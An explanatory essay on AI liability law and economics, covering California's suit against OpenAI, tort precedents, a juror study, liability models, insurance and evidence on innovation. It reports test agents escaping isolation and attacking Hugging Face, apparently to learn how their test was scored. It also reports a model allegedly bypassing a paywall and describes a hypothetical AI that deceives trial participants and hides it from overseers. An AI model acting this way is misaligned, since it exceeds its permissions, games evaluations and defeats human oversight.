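These are largely the questions the Taskforce thinks English law can already answer. The advisers listed by the American Law Institute include judges, academics, claimants' lawyers, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The work is unfinished, and only members and participants can read the drafts. Most American states adopted the strict product liability rule that the institute published in 1965, so if its principles appear before the first appeal rulings on AI agents, they could fill the gap in many states at once.

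### California v OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was meant to be isolated. Hundreds of agents reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

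California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November in a San Francisco state court.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the danger broadly. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without the protections it gives its public models, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that agents had got out. It does not allege that OpenAI expected that attack. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of these failures and because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly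 a decade. It adds that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious most of the incidents were. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide those details and has answered the subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

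Bonta makes two claims. One relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards. A court can decide whether a company's statements were misleading without filling a legal gap. Penalties under this law go up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if the judge counted eighty losses of control, and $2.5 billion if the judge counted a million misled Californians.

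The other claim is public nuisance. English kings used this doctrine against people who blocked highways, and California's 1872 code extends it to harmful conditions that affect "an entire community or neighborhood". In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had to pay to remove lead paint from old houses, because they had promoted the paint decades earlier despite knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply the doctrine to opioid marketing and overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

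Bonta now wants to apply public nuisance to the way a company tests software, but the public right at stake is hard to identify. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at Hugging Face violated one company's rights and did not interfere with any right shared by the public. The state contends that the danger extends to everyone who depends on a connected computer. According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), the complaint mentions "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions". Extending the doctrine this way seems reasonable if agents really do keep escaping, so the 80 incidents matter more to the case than the details of the July attack. The Florida Attorney General's Office also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance in its own suit, which is mainly about harm to ChatGPT's users, so two states are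 trying to apply the same old doctrine to quite different conduct.

Public nuisance law fits this case well because the state can challenge OpenAI's own decisions about testing. OpenAI trained the agents, ran them and designed the environment, so the court doesn't have to divide responsibility among several firms or compare an agent to an employee. The court can also order the company to change its practices, which the court in *Rylands* did not need to do once the mill owners' reservoir was empty. Bonta wants such an order, civil penalties and, according to the Associated Press, the profits from the risky practices.

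The suit would not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. Other victims might not have one. In a 2019 decision about a gas leak near Los Angeles, California's supreme court held that local businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence. If an escaped agent shut down a payment network for a week, shops might be unable to recover their lost sales, even if the state got its order.

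OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions. Other developers have also had incidents. The suit that the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits brought against five companies alleges that one of Anthropic's models bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data.

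As a legal defence, though, the reply may help the state, because if every major developer has seen agents escape, the next escape is plainly foreseeable. Common practice also does not prove reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug companies supplied radios, but an American appeals court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Pusateri's point is better as an argument about the remedy, since, as the judge in Hunt's case noted, an order against OpenAI alone would not bind its competitors.

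The case was less than three weeks old in early December, so nobody knows how the court will react. A judge with a pro-innovation default would read "public" narrowly and leave the matter to Congress, where a broad AI bill that OpenAI supports has not passed. A judge with a precautionary default would find the repeated escapes enough to justify an order. A judge who practised regulatory deference might ask whether OpenAI had complied with California's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports, and end the inquiry if it had. The precedents on paint and opioids could support either side, so the judge's default could well decide the case.

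### When a person commits the crime

OpenAI is making a very different argument in the case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. It denies that it had any duty to warn. American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from someone else's crime unless the defendant has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, such as the therapist's relationship with a patient in *Tarasoff*. OpenAI has a much more distant relationship with each of its hundreds of millions of users.

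None of this helps OpenAI against California, because no criminal came between the company and Hugging Face, and a firm ordinarily has a duty of care over dangers its own conduct creates. One court could accept OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University case while another holds the company responsible for its escaped agents. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is harder, because OpenAI had already flagged the attacker's account. British Columbia has now sued over it too, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

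English law has a closer precedent for escapes in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Officers had taken young offenders to an island for training and, according to a yacht's owners, gone to bed and left them unsupervised. Several tried to escape by boat and damaged the yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the owners a duty of care even though the offenders had chosen to act as they did, because the officers had control over them and this kind of damage was likely.

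The judges limited the duty to property near the place of escape. That limit makes sense for an island but little sense for an agent with internet access, which can reach a computer in Australia as easily as one next door. The developer's potential liability is enormous if every connected computer counts as nearby, but if none does, the developer is not liable in negligence even when it contains the agents carelessly. English courts would have to choose between these positions or find one in between.

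### Where jurors put the machine's share of the blame

Jurors may want to blame an AI system, but they cannot legally assign fault to it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied who gets that blame instead. They recruited 199 Americans online and taught them simplified legal tests for fault. Each participant judged two of four written scenarios: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

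About 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault in at least one scenario. In 73% of the answers that blamed the AI, some of its share later went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure counts every answer in which the company received less than the AI's whole share. On a stricter measure, which allows for participants who scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, the victim or the user received extra blame in 27% of the answers.

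Three participants who gave identical first answers on the leaked manuscript show the difference. Suppose the loss was $100,000 and each party pays only its own share.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system | Victim is owed | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| AI's share goes to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 | $55,000 |
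| All shares scaled up | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Blame moves to victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 | $30,000 |

If the user has no money, the victim collects only what the company pays, which is $25,000 less in the last row than in the second.

Real trials may differ a lot, partly because jurors decide together and these participants answered alone. No comparison group answered twice with the AI system still on the list, so some of the change in answers may be ordinary inconsistency. In two of the scenarios, the company had not contributed to the harm, so it was reasonable not to give it the AI system's share of the fault. The researchers also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so the study doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between them.

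A rule that treated the AI system like an employee would prevent these leaks, because an employer is liable for an employee's whole share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for making the employer liable for all the damages.

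Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrower change, which would let a victim collect the full amount owed from any careless company or user that contributed to the harm. Jurors might respond by inventing some fault for an innocent company to make sure the victim gets paid. In the last stage of the experiment, the researchers explained rules of this kind to some participants and showed them the resulting payments. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed a legal threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50%, which would have barred any payment, to 49%, and gave the same reasons as before. The proposal would protect victims when the user cannot pay, but not when jurors shift the machine's blame onto the victims.

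## How each default changes a developer's incentives to prevent catastrophe

When jurors shift a machine's share of the blame onto the victim, the company pays less, and companies that expect this have less reason to prevent accidents. According to economists who study law, a firm that cares only about money buys a precaution if it costs less than the liability the firm expects it to remove. The defaults therefore affect how careful a developer is even before any trial, because the developer chooses its precautions based on what it expects a court to do.

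Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, built the standard economic model of accident liability. A firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss L. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible, which means spending on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. The firm minimises x plus its expected payments to victims. If it always pays for the whole loss, its interests match society's. Each legal rule below makes the firm's interests differ from society's in a different way.

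### One safeguard under five rules

Suppose a developer can add a safeguard to its model for $20 million a year. Without it, the model has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm, for example by helping criminals shut down hospital networks. The safeguard cuts that chance to 0.2%. Expected harm falls from $50 million a year to $10 million, so the safeguard is worth $40 million a year to society, twice its cost.

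Under strict liability, a developer that can pay in full saves $40 million and installs the safeguard.

Under negligence, the victims must prove carelessness. Suppose they would succeed only 30% of the time, with or without the safeguard, because the model is opaque and the developer's logs are incomplete. The safeguard then reduces the developer's expected liability by $12 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't install it. Even if installing it guaranteed a successful defence, the developer would save only $15 million (30% of $50 million), which is still less than the cost.

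If courts apply a pro-innovation default and leave the loss with the victims, adding a safeguard saves the developer nothing in damages. The same is true if a court treats a regulator's approval as a complete defence and the regulator approved the model without the safeguard. The developer would still lose customers and staff after a disaster, but these losses might be far smaller than the harm.

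Finally, suppose liability is strict but the developer has only $2 billion. It can never pay more than that, so the safeguard saves it 0.8% of $2 billion, or $16 million, and the developer again doesn't adopt it.

| Rule | Yearly saving to the developer | Installs the $20 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, able to pay in full | $40 million | Yes |
| Negligence, 30% chance of proof | $12 million | No |
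| Pro-innovation default | Nothing | No |
| Approval as a complete defence | Nothing | Only if the regulator requires it |
| Strict liability, $2 billion of assets | $16 million | No |

The table omits precautionary orders because they work by command. A developer ordered to install the safeguard must do so or face penalties for disobeying the court, regardless of how much money it has or how well victims could prove their case. But the judge has to know that the safeguard exists and is worth its price. If the judge ordered a $60 million safeguard with the same effect, society would lose $20 million a year, whereas a strictly liable developer would have chosen not to install it.

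The developer has to decide on the safeguard before a court has filled the gap, so it does not know which row of the table applies. If it thinks a court is equally likely to impose strict liability or to leave the loss with the victims, the safeguard saves it $20 million on average, which equals its cost. If it thinks strict liability is any less likely than that, the safeguard costs more than it saves on average, and the developer has a financial reason to skip it.

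### When nobody knows the standard

Uncertainty about the law can also make firms spend too much on precautions. In the 1980s the legal scholars Richard Craswell and John Calfee analysed what firms do when they cannot tell exactly how much care a court will require. A careless firm may escape liability, which weakens the incentive to take care. But a careful firm may be held liable by mistake, and it can reduce that risk by doing more than the law requires. Firms that can predict the standard fairly well therefore tend to exceed it slightly, while firms that can hardly predict it tend to do too little, because extra care gives them little protection.

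Suppose the developer has installed its safeguard and is considering an outside audit for $4 million. The audit would lower the chance of harm from 0.2% to 0.15%, preventing $2.5 million of expected harm, which is less than the audit costs. But if it would also cut the chance that a court finds the developer careless from 50% to 5%, expected liability falls from $5 million to less than $400,000. The developer then buys the audit, mainly for its effect on a jury. A negligence rule can therefore lead developers to spend too much on precautions that are visible to courts and too little on the rest.

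Courts applying negligence also rarely consider whether a developer should have released a model at all. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, illustrates this with a driver who hits a pedestrian. Courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Suppose the developer's model earns $25 million a year, or $5 million after paying for the safeguard, and still causes $10 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would withdraw the model, but under negligence a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution would keep it running. The release decision may matter more for advanced AI than any single safeguard, since even the best available care may leave a serious risk.

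### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a judgment-proof firm treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. His example was an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may spend too little on safety, and may build a plant that should not be built at all.

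In Shavell's model, the problem is milder under negligence, because proper care frees the firm from liability entirely, while under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. A strictly liable developer needs at least $2.5 billion in assets for the safeguard to be worth its $20 million cost, which is 0.8% of that amount. If courts never made mistakes about negligence, a developer would need only $2 billion, because the safeguard would remove the whole 1% chance of losing everything. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds the opposite ranking when care costs money rather than effort. A firm that goes bankrupt could not have kept the money it spent on safety anyway, so care effectively costs it less. Shavell notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, and at a 1% chance it hardly matters.

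Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose to separate two problems that economists used to treat as one, firms that escape being sued and firms that cannot pay. The distinction is useful here because the remedies differ. If victims can prove their case only 30% of the time, a court could multiply the damages by three and a third, so that on average the developer pays for all the harm. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky have defended punitive damages on this ground. But multiplying the damages has no effect on the developer with $2 billion, because it already loses everything.

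The leading developers are much richer than that. A firm able to pay $1 trillion reaches the cap only when the harm exceeds that amount. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. A trillion-dollar firm could pay for the hurricane but not the pandemic. It may be able to pay much less than its market value, however, because a large part of an AI company's value rests on investors' hope of future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any trial. A rich company could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little money, since courts seldom make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

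Users who deliberately cause harm are often the least able to pay damages. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of terrorists who build a weapon with an AI system's help. The threat of damages will not deter them, which leaves the developer as the only defendant worth suing.

### Liability and regulation together

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared liability and regulation as ways of controlling risk by asking who knows more about the danger, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better if firms understand their risks better than officials do, and it costs less to run because courts get involved only after an accident. Regulation works better if firms could not pay for the harm or would probably never be sued.

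Developers know far more about their advanced AI models than any agency does, which favors liability. The case for regulation is that a catastrophe could exceed what any developer can pay, and victims may struggle to trace the cause. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that when officials lack knowledge and firms can escape paying, using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone.

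One reason to reject approval as a complete defence is that it removes the liability incentive to adopt safeguards the regulator has not considered. Suppose the regulator requires the $20 million safeguard but has not heard of a $2 million improvement that would halve the remaining $10 million of expected harm. A strictly liable developer would buy the improvement because it reduces its expected liability by $5 million, but a developer whose approval protects it from every claim would not. If approval is only evidence of care, the regulator's rule still sets a minimum, and the threat of liability can push developers to do more.

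### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Now suppose that the same model also has a 0.01% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, which nobody could compensate, and that the safeguard cuts this chance to 0.002%. Expected harm from this source falls from $100 million a year to $20 million. The safeguard is now worth $120 million a year to society, but a developer that can pay for little more than the $5 billion harm still counts only about $40 million of that benefit. It would buy this safeguard but reject an equally effective one that cost $60 million a year, leaving society $60 million a year worse off.

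*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes imposing this missing liability before a catastrophe happens. When an AI accident causes harm small enough to compensate but seems as though it could easily have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms the participants, and they sue. The developer could not have been sure that the system would limit such deception to a small drug trial.

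*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post in which Weil explains the calculation, gives a formula for each claimant's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, $100 million in the example. CP is the claimant's ordinary compensation, here $5 billion if the hospitals and patients sue together. CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected, which is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. EP is the extent to which precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that figure over all the compensable harms. With only one kind of accident, EP and EA are equal and cancel out. The result is $100 million × ($5 billion ÷ $50 million), or $10 billion on top of the $5 billion in compensation.

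The award is large enough to make up for its rarity. Without the safeguard, the developer has a 1% chance each year of paying the extra $10 billion. That is an expected cost of $100 million a year, equal to the expected catastrophic harm. With the safeguard, the chance falls to 0.2% and the expected cost to $20 million. The safeguard therefore saves the developer another $80 million a year, which raises the safeguard's private value to the full $120 million.

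This works only if CT means the harm expected in advance. The same post also describes estimating CT by working out how much harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $5 billion and the award falls to $100 million. The developer has only a 1% chance of paying it, so the expected cost is $1 million a year, far too little to change its decisions.

In Weil's example, a hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil divides the $2 billion among the participants, giving them $20 million each. That would be right only if releasing the system was certain to lead to such a lawsuit. If the chance was 10%, each participant would have to receive $200 million to achieve Weil's stated aim, which is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to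 cause.

Because of the last part of the formula, a developer cannot reduce its punitive damages by fixing problems unrelated to the catastrophic risk. Suppose the model also has a 1% chance each year of causing an unrelated $5 billion billing error. EP is zero for that error, so its victims receive ordinary compensation but no punitive damages. The award over the hospital attack stays at $10 billion whether or not the developer fixes the billing system.

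### Who would insure it

A developer with $2 billion could not pay $15 billion, so Weil also wants the law to require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could get neither insurance nor enough money from investors would not be allowed to release the model. Developers who sincerely believe their models are harmless might ignore a liability they never expect to face, but they would still have to pay the insurance premium.

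In the example, a fair premium for $15 billion of cover is $150 million a year without the safeguard (1% of $15 billion) and $30 million with it. Installing the safeguard saves even the small developer the full $120 million a year.

That depends on whether the insurer can tell if the safeguard is running. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance strengthens the incentive to take care if insurers can observe it, but generally weakens the incentive if they cannot. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, a fully insured developer saves nothing by installing the safeguard. Its incentive is then weaker than it was without insurance, when it had $2 billion of its own to lose. Shavell's earlier paper observed that insurers can easily check whether a plant has a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators.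 Likewise, an insurer could check that a developer has installed monitoring software, but it would be much harder to check whether the staff act on the alerts.

The available cover is also too small. Weil said in the interview that existing policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, while the law paper treated anything below $1 trillion as insurable. Weil would start by assuming a low limit and let developers prove that they can buy more cover. Even the $15 billion in the example would strain the current market. Insurers also need their customers' losses to be fairly independent, and Weil and colleagues warn that one faulty model could cause many applications to fail at once. An insurer that covered a thousand hospitals using the same model could become judgment-proof.

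Friedman proposes that developers insure one another. If one caused a catastrophe that it could not pay for, the others would cover the rest in proportion to how risky each firm was, much as American reactor operators share the cost of a nuclear accident. Suppose the developer with $2 billion causes the $5 billion harm, so that its rivals owe $3 billion. The safeguard would save the developer $16 million a year and its rivals $24 million. The developer needs only another $4 million to make the safeguard worthwhile, so its rivals would gain by paying that amount or by pressing it to adopt the safeguard.

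This idea is attractive, but it works only if rivals know about the missing safeguard and are free to negotiate over it. Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to remove doubt about whether they may negotiate. He also warns that if a developer must spend all its money before the others contribute, less careful companies might acquire its staff and technology.

### Whether liability should come first

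van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think that injury claims should supplement regulation and that, if forced to choose, governments should probably choose regulation. Apart from the limits on what firms can pay, they point out that judges sometimes cut off liability because it is enormous, as Judge Hunt did with the Syracuse fire. Lawsuits can also take years or decades, and most end in settlements that make no law. And liability deters only developers who see the danger, so the firms that release models most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the risk.

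Weil replied that regulators face a harder version of the same problem, because they have to estimate how dangerous a model is before it fails, with less information than a jury would have afterward. They must also know which precautions would work, although nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. On delay, Weil answered that a legislature could announce strict liability and punitive damages in advance, since developers respond to what they expect to pay.

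That reply is strong on knowledge but weaker on timing, because it depends on legislation and so gives up the hope that courts would fill the gap by themselves. Weil has also conceded a good deal to regulation, accepting that liability works poorly across borders and that no court would hold a developer liable because its published model led a rival to rush and cause an accident. But Weil still wants any federal rules to preserve injury claims expressly. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more open to a liability shield for developers that follow set rules or standards. They think it might balance innovation with safety, but warn that it could freeze safety practices while the industry is still learning.

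### Judges, juries and the Constitution

American courts would have to change several rules to adopt Weil's plan. They could impose strict liability by treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Weil thinks this would be a modest step but does not expect courts to take it unprompted. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and changing that would be a much bigger step. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* emphasises that the law also differs from state to state. Weil would value even a single state trying the scheme, but developers elsewhere could not be sure which state's law would govern a disaster.

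Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distrusts the courts more generally. He objects to the "casino dynamics" of American injury law, in which a few lucky claimants win huge sums, and warns that judges and juries could extend liability to software without any legislature voting for it. He suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risks between a developer and its customers, in exchange for protection from injury claims. A reader replied that the disputed cases mostly involve strangers who have no contract with the developer, and who would bear the loss if a careless developer were protected. Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the strangers would have no say in the terms. Ball also accepts that the contracts would not suit catastrophes, and he expects liability alone to do little to prevent them because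 managers tend to put such extreme risks out of their minds.

Weil argues that juries do not need to be accurate, as long as their errors do not lean one way. If some awards are too high and others too low, a developer still expects to pay about the right amount. But this holds only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose it has exactly $15 billion. If juries always award $5 billion in compensation and $10 billion in punitive damages, it pays the full $15 billion. If they award the same compensation but are equally likely to add no punitive damages or $20 billion, the average award is still $15 billion, but the developer pays either $5 billion or the $15 billion it has, an average of $10 billion.

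The constitutional limits on punitive damages are a harder objection to answer. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages will seldom be lawful if they are ten or more times the compensation, and suggested that when the compensation is large, the limit may be equal to the compensation. The ratio in the hospital example is only two to one, but if a court limited punitive damages to the amount of the compensation, $5 billion, the safeguard's value to the developer would fall from $120 million to $80 million. The ratio in Weil's drug trial is 200 to one, well above both limits.

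*Philip Morris v Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case, and Weil's award is almost entirely for harm to other people that has not happened. An earlier ruling, *TXO v Alliance* (1993), had let a jury consider the harm that a scheme might have caused, but in 2007 the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the claimant. Weil thinks a statute warning developers in advance would largely meet the Court's concern about fair notice. It would not obviously meet the objection about other victims. A legislature might do better to make developers pay a penalty to the state, although the Constitution also limits fines.

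### Hiding the warning signs

Liability can discourage developers from investigating their models' risks. Under negligence, an internal report on those risks may later help a victim prove that the developer knew about them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, treat doing so as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks.

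Strict liability removes much of the reason to stay ignorant, because the developer pays regardless of what it knew. Weil's scheme partly restores that reason. N depends on what a reasonable person would have estimated from the information the developer had or should have had, so a developer with few records could argue for a smaller award. Victims could reply that it should have had more information, but they would need an expert to show what proper tests would have found. A duty to test and keep the results would therefore help the scheme a great deal.

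A developer might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The formula partly corrects for this. Suppose a filter halves the chance of a hospital attack but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. CT falls to $25 million and the punitive award doubles to $20 billion, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay at $100 million. But if the filter prevents every small accident, nobody sues, and the developer pays nothing for the catastrophic risk.

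The scheme fails well before that point, because the award has to grow as near misses become rarer. A developer with $10 billion available for punitive damages can pay the right amount only if near misses have at least a 1% chance each year. If the chance were 0.01%, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Insurance does not solve this, because insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, and they would expect almost none. Weil accepts that liability works badly where near misses are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to expect them to be unlikely. But a model might behave well until it is able to do great damage. Its developer might then never face a smaller claim, so only an order or a regulation could make the developer pay for the safeguard.

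## What the evidence says about liability, safety and innovation

The calculations in the hospital example assume that a firm responds to the damages it expects to pay. People who want judges to go easy on new technology make the same assumption when they fear that liability will lead firms to give up useful products. Chander's account of the American internet industry also relies on it. Economists have tested the assumption on manufacturers, doctors and pilots, and found that liability often changes behaviour, but not always the behaviour lawmakers meant to change.

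### Research and new products

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At their average level, liability costs raised the share of revenue that firms spent on research by 15%, probably because a firm that pays for injuries gains more from inventing a safer product. At very high levels, they reduced research. The study compared different firms at one point in time, so research-heavy firms may have paid more for insurance because their products were new. It is also unclear whether an advanced AI developer's liability costs would be high enough to reduce its research.

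Limits on liability can reduce invention too. Many American states cap damages for pain and suffering in malpractice suits. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that states with laws limiting doctors' liability produced fewer patents on medical devices, and an earlier draft estimated that the caps reduced these patents by roughly 14%. The likely reason is that doctors who worry less about lawsuits buy fewer devices that reduce risk. The effect was strongest in the fields of medicine where patients sue most, but the laws did not seem to affect the best or the worst patents.

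The best evidence that liability can stifle a technology comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its product began to break up inside patients. The patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek about five cents' worth of raw material per implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total from the jaw implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but spent ten years and more than $40 million defending itself. DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, and in a survey about 60% of material suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

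Patenting of implants then fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants, the main targets of the lawsuits, so the fall was not just a reaction to those products' failures. American firms also cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients and firms at least $4.1 billion a year, though that figure does not fully count the injuries those devices would have caused.

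In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants and their materials were not defective. Patenting recovered within about five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence "only suggestive" because device makers had also found other suppliers and promised to cover their suppliers' legal costs.

Existing law already favoured DuPont, as its record at trial shows. The cost and uncertainty of proving this in hundreds of cases drove suppliers away, and the 1998 Act helped by letting them ask for an early dismissal. Defenders of Section 230 make the same argument about small websites. Judges who favour new technology therefore do little to help a company that has to wait ten years for a ruling.

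The implant case also supports Goldman's fear that developers will stop licensing their models if courts make them liable for other firms' apps. A developer that earns $5,000 a year from a small medical start-up has little reason to risk a $40 million legal defence. But it is unlikely to withdraw its own chatbot, which brings in most of its revenue. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to withdraw mainly where the risky customers are small firms that might go bankrupt, and where the parties cannot easily agree in advance who will pay for an accident.

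### What firms do while a case is running

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. In a normal year, a firm had about a 37% chance of applying to market a new device in a category that at some point drew mass lawsuits. During the lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. For competitors selling the same kind of device, the chance fell about half as much.

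Applications recovered by about the second year after the litigation ended. Firms did not patent less, and the effect did not spread to other kinds of device. The effect was much milder than industry groups had feared, although seven years is a long time for patients to wait for a better hip joint. One cause of the delay is that redesigning a product during a lawsuit may give the claimants evidence that the old design was defective.

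The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation also seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with them, and firms filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they cannot say how much the risk to each patient fell.

### Whether liability makes people safer

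The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. The maker could do little about a plane it had sold 18 years earlier, so any sudden change in accidents at that age had to come from owners and pilots. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used this cutoff and found that accidents became less likely once owners lost the right to sue. Pilots flew these aircraft less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. A rough comparison suggested that the chance of an accident had fallen by 38%, but the estimate with better controls was 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution.

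This is good evidence that people who can protect themselves take more care when nobody will compensate them. It may apply to the retailer that relied on an AI application, because the retailer could have checked the output. It does not apply to patients in a hospital that criminals have shut down, because those patients could not have done anything about the model. The study's design also does not show whether makers build new planes less carefully when they expect fewer lawsuits.

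Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they blame this rise for a 90% fall in sales. Owners kept flying old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Helland and Tabarrok report that Cessna and Beech left the market because of liability and came back soon after the 1994 Act. But liability was probably only one cause of the fall in sales, which happened during a deep recession with very high interest rates. Even after the Act, sales never came close to their 1978 level.

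Researchers have studied doctors more than any other group. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals that face a greater risk of lawsuits provide better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link to the risk of lawsuits and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of hospital readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link.

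Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, offer an explanation. Earlier research had measured how much pressure the law puts on doctors, but not what it pressures them to do. Courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do, so a doctor who follows custom is safe from liability whether damages are large or small. Capping damages therefore made almost no difference to the quality of care. But when some states replaced local custom with a national standard, care improved substantially where the new standard was higher and did not get worse where it was lower.

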